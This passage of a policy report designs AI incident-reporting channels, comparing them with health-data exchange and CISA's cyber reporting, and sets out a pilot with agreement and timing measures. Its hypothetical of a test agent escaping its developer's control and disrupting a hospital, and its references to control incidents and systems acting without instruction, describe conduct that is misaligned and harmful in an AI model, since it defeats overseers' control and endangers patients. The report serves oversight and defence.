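Good standards don't guarantee that organizations will share data either. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, runs a free service for sharing threat indicators, built on STIX and TAXII. In 2024 the inspector general of CISA's parent department reported that the number of indicators shared through the service had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major contributor had stopped sending them.

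### Which job each one suits

| Job | Best fit | Why | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent alerts | Direct messages | The sender often knows who is exposed, and nobody has to search for anything | Misses anyone who isn't on the contact list |
| Regulatory filings | Central register | The authority needs a dated copy that the company can't quietly change | One break-in could expose every filing |
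| Evaluation archives | Central register for results, federated queries for prompts, replies and logs | Results are small and mostly safe to publish, but the files behind them may not be | A holder may answer a query incompletely |

A person should have to acknowledge each alert, since an automatic receipt shows only that a server is working. If nobody does so within an hour, the sender should phone.

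Disease reporting is the best precedent for regulatory filings. When a patient may have an illness that doctors must report, the hospital's software creates a case report and sends it to a central hub. The hub checks the report against the rules of each state or local health department that may be entitled to it, forwards it where the rules require, and notifies the hospital of what it did. eHealth Exchange, which also carries federated queries, says it has passed on 132.5 million of these reports.

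An AI hub could do the same for the legal thresholds described earlier. A developer would enter the facts once, and the hub would list the authorities whose definitions the event might meet. A person would still have to confirm each match. Unless legislators or regulators accepted delivery to the hub as a valid filing, the developer would have to file everything again.

### Why certification was not enough

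Conformance testing checks that a system's records follow the standard and that other systems can read them. Under TEFCA, a prospective hub must pass conformance tests and then exchange test records with existing hubs before it can join.

The second step matters because certified medical software has often produced files that other software could not easily use. For *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?* (2014), D'Amore and colleagues contacted 107 health technology organisations and collected 91 sample patient summaries from 21 products. They checked the samples by hand, with the federal certification programme's validator and with other software, and discussed the results with the makers. They found 615 errors and variations in how the products expressed the same kind of information.

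The makers volunteered these samples, so the study can't show how common each fault was in hospitals. They probably sent some of their better work, though, which makes the result more worrying. Some of the variations broke no rule, because the standard allowed several ways to write the same fact. A product could pass certification with any of them, even if the receiving product could read only one.

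Even a readable record may go unused. An ONC data brief on American hospitals in 2023 gives four figures that people often merge into one:

| What hospitals reported for 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| Found, sent, received and integrated outside records at least sometimes | 70% |
| Did all four routinely | 43% |
| Routinely had outside information available when treating patients | 71% |
| Had clinicians who routinely used it | 42% |

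The last figure suggests that in many hospitals the information arrives but clinicians don't regularly use it. Someone who saw only the first or third figure would conclude that exchange was working in most hospitals. Hospital staff supplied these answers themselves, and 100% would be the wrong target because clinicians don't need outside records for every patient. But a gap of 29 percentage points between having the information and using it is too large to ignore.

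An AI exchange should therefore test receivers as well as senders. The operator could give every member the same 20 invented records and ask when the harm ended, which snapshot was running, and whether the reporter said there were no safeguards or left the field blank. A member fails if its software accepts all 20 files but gives wrong answers. The operator should repeat the test after each new version of the standard. It should also occasionally check real records, because software that passes the test may behave differently once a customer has adjusted it.

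### Today's channels and their duplicate filings

AI developers already have several places to file incident reports, and more will open in January 2027. Suppose that in February an agent under test escapes its developer's control, disrupts a hospital's computers, and a patient is seriously injured as a result. If the developer is large enough for all the laws to apply, the filings could look like this:

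| Recipient | Who files | Deadline | State of the channel in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Developer | Without undue delay | Open |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Open |
| New York's new AI office, DIGIT | Developer | 72 hours | Duty starts in January |
| Illinois | Developer | 72 hours | Duty starts in January |
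| US federal government | Developer | "Immediately", according to the White House task force | Process under design |
| CISA | Hospital | 72 hours, if a pending rule is in force and covers the hospital | Voluntary for now |

If every recipient wanted a first report and one update, the two organisations would write 12 documents about one event. The hospital would also need a warning from the developer, which none of these filings would provide by itself.

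The federal row is the least certain. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the task force does not include CISA, and that experts think it could therefore struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. CISA already has a reporting portal and helped write the October guidance on control incidents, so leaving it out seems likely to produce a second portal. NIST lists incident information sharing as an area for future work.

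The guidance at least covers information flowing in several directions. NIST, NSA and CISA treat coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and publishing as three separate practices. They also advise developers to set up a way for outsiders to report incidents to them. Such a channel would have helped Hugging Face trace its intruder in July.

Another problem in New York, according to Matias and Zhang, is that the state's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They argue that reducing the burden of reporting would improve the data. A form that asks developers for facts they have already entered elsewhere adds to that burden.

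### What CISA's form and rule show about harmonisation

On 9 November 2026 CISA released a revised form for reporting cyber incidents. The form now uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, so that analysts can recognise when different organisations are describing the same campaign. CISA also removed duplicate questions and estimates that a response takes 30 minutes to prepare and complete (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*).

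An AI incident form could copy several features of CISA's form. Anyone can submit a report without an account, but people who sign in can save a draft and follow up later. Reporters include personal information only if CISA needs it to understand the incident. They submit malicious files through a separate form, linked by the incident number, to keep dangerous material out of the main record. The required core of a report can also be short. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, in a 2024 version, ask federal agencies for seven items, including the effect on services, the time of first detection and a contact.

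Getting several agencies to share one form is much harder than improving one agency's form. The 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 legal deadline to finish it. Its new target was September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), which attributes some of the delay to a shutdown of CISA's parent department.

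The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Many of the comments on the draft had asked for a narrower scope, less work and closer alignment with other federal rules. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), the national cyber director says "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. But CISA's announcement of the new form doesn't mention whether companies will use it under the rule.

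The underlying difficulty is that each agency has its own legal powers and purposes. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a consultant's article, notes that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. A shared web page can't change those differences, but it can save the reporter from entering the same information repeatedly, which is worth doing while legislators debate definitions.

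AI still has far fewer reporting rules, so harmonising them should be easier now than in five years. But waiting for every authority to agree could easily take as long as CIRCIA has, so an exchange should start with the facts they all need.

### A twelve-month pilot

A small trial could test most of this before anyone builds a permanent system, and Singapore's proposed trial could follow the same order.

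| Months | Work | Move on when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recruit about ten participants: three developers, two deployers, two outside evaluators, two authorities and a public incident database | Each has named a contact and a deputy |
| 2–3 | Sign an agreement on permitted uses, confidentiality and leaving the pilot | Every participant has signed |
| 4 | Fix the core fields for both kinds of record | Each participant can read test records from two others |
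| 5–6 | Convert 160 old cases | Two people have coded every case independently |
| 7–8 | Run exercises | Every urgent alert reaches a person within four hours |
| 9–11 | Exchange live records | The three months are over |
| 12 | Review the results and decide whether to continue | The group has published its decision and the figures behind it |

The agreement comes before the fields because participants will want to know how others may use their answers before they agree to give them. Expecting ten sets of lawyers to agree on a text in two months is optimistic. It would help to start from an existing text, such as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, and to limit the pilot to learning and alerts. Participants would continue to file legally required reports separately. If an authority can't promise to keep pilot records away from its enforcement staff, it could take part in the exercises but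 stay out of the live exchange.

The core fields should be the eleven proposed earlier for incidents and those in the stricter profile for evaluations. Nobody should add a field during the pilot unless a real case needs it.

Old cases are useful because participants can argue about them without a deadline. At CISA's estimate of 30 minutes per form, having two people each code 160 cases would take 160 hours, or about four weeks of one person's time. Public cases alone would be a poor test because they rarely include which tools an agent had, so each developer should contribute at least ten of its own, with customers' names removed. The evaluators should also convert some old results into records and have another participant rerun a few of them using only the record.

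The exercises should include awkward situations. One could begin on a Saturday night. In another, a deployer would report strange traffic without knowing whose agent caused it, so each developer would have to search its logs. A third could start with a mistaken report that the sender later withdraws, to test whether every recipient deletes or corrects its copy. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers run drills that cover reporting as well as detection and recovery.

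Three months of live use may produce no serious incidents, so participants should also exchange near misses and new evaluation results. Low volume alone shouldn't end the pilot. TEFCA would have looked like a failure if judged on its first year, but it carried about 45 times as many documents in 2025 as in all the time before. The group should decide in month 1 which results would make it stop, because after a year of work people can usually find a reason to continue.

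### Measuring whether it works

Four measures would show where the channel is failing. The numbers below are invented.

To measure how well conversion preserves meaning, a participant converts records from its own format to the common one and back, then checks whether each value still means the same thing. For example, 160 records with 11 fields each contain 1,760 values. If 1,584 keep their meaning, the rate is 1,584 ÷ 1,760 = 90%.

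That average could hide a serious fault. If one participant's format has no field for the date when the affected party heard, all 160 dates would disappear, and only 16 other values would be wrong. The survival rate would be 0% for that field and about 99% for the rest. The pilot should therefore publish a rate for each field and count an "unknown" that comes back blank as a loss.

**Agreement between coders.** Two people read the same 160 cases and decide whether the system acted without instruction.

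| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 96 | 20 | 116 |
| **Coder A: no** | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| **Total** | 108 | 52 | 160 |

They agree on 96 + 32 = 128 cases, or 80%. But two people who mostly answer "yes" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Coder A says "yes" in 72.5% of cases and Coder B in 67.5%. By chance they would both say "yes" in 0.725 × 0.675 = 48.9% of cases and both say "no" in 0.275 × 0.325 = 8.9%. The unrounded figures add up to an expected agreement of 57.9%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.579) ÷ (1 − 0.579) = 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

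A kappa of 0.53 is too low for a field that may determine whether an event counts as a control incident. The coders should compare the 32 disputed cases, and the group should then rewrite the definition and test it on new cases. With 160 cases, the plausible range for kappa is roughly 0.38 to 0.67, but with only 40 it would be 0.23 to 0.82, which is too wide to show whether agreement is weak or strong.

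Kappa can also mislead when nearly every case has the same answer. If two coders both said "yes" to 38 of 40 cases and disagreed on the other two, with each coder saying "no" once, they would agree 95% of the time but have a kappa slightly below zero. The pilot should publish the raw agreement alongside kappa.

**Time to recipient.** Timing should start at detection and end when a named person at the receiving organisation acknowledges the record. Suppose five alerts take 2, 3, 3, 5 and 70 hours, the last because it sat unread over a weekend. That longest delay is the one to fix, but nobody could identify it from the median of 3 hours or the average of 16.6.

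**Actions taken.** Recipients report what they did in response to each record within 60 days, such as testing their own model, changing a safeguard or warning a customer. If they open 40 of 60 records and act on 9, the action rate is 9 ÷ 60, or 15%. Recipients may exaggerate to look diligent, so the operator should ask for evidence in a sample of cases. A low rate isn't necessarily bad, because one record that prevents a break-in could justify the whole pilot, but a rate of zero after three months would be hard to defend.

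### Why more reports may not mean more danger

The number of reports is the easiest figure to collect and the easiest to misread. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used self-driving cars as a test case for how well that number tracks real events. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. The study compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, which depends mainly on news coverage.

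The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two sets of monthly figures was only 0.123. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to 0.199 at best, which was still not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, separately for each source, ranging from no evidence of a harm to a rare and controlled one. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, so kappa was (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. The paper reports 85 months of overlap, but the dates it gives span 74. The exact figures are therefore somewhat uncertain, though no plausible correction would raise kappa enough to show good agreement.

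Some of the mismatch was inevitable, because journalists don't cover minor bumps and the database includes incidents outside California. A news-based database may still be a good way to find new kinds of failure, but it can't show whether failures are becoming more common.

Mandatory reports have a similar problem unless somebody also measures use. Suppose developers report 12 control incidents in one quarter and 18 in the next, while agent runs grow from 2 million to 6 million. Reports have risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 6 to 3 per million runs. California's mileage reports make this calculation possible for cars. In the study, news-reported incidents stayed flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall, though the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

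Nobody reports deepfake use, so Abraham and colleagues had to estimate it from the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub. They propose that panels of experts combine such data with their own knowledge to judge which phase a harm has reached. The proposal is sensible, but their evidence for it is thin because they worked through the car data themselves and did not test whether independent panels would reach the same answers.

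AI developers could supply much better figures than GitHub popularity. The pilot should ask them for monthly totals of agent runs that at least separate internal tests from customer use, and agents with live internet access from those without it. The totals need to be split because a million runs that summarise documents carry much less risk than a million that can submit forms.

The totals also need a note on how thoroughly each developer searched for incidents, since a search can miss cases, as Anthropic's first one did. A developer that starts checking all its transcripts will probably report more incidents even if its agents are behaving better, and one that stops checking can reduce its reported rate to zero.
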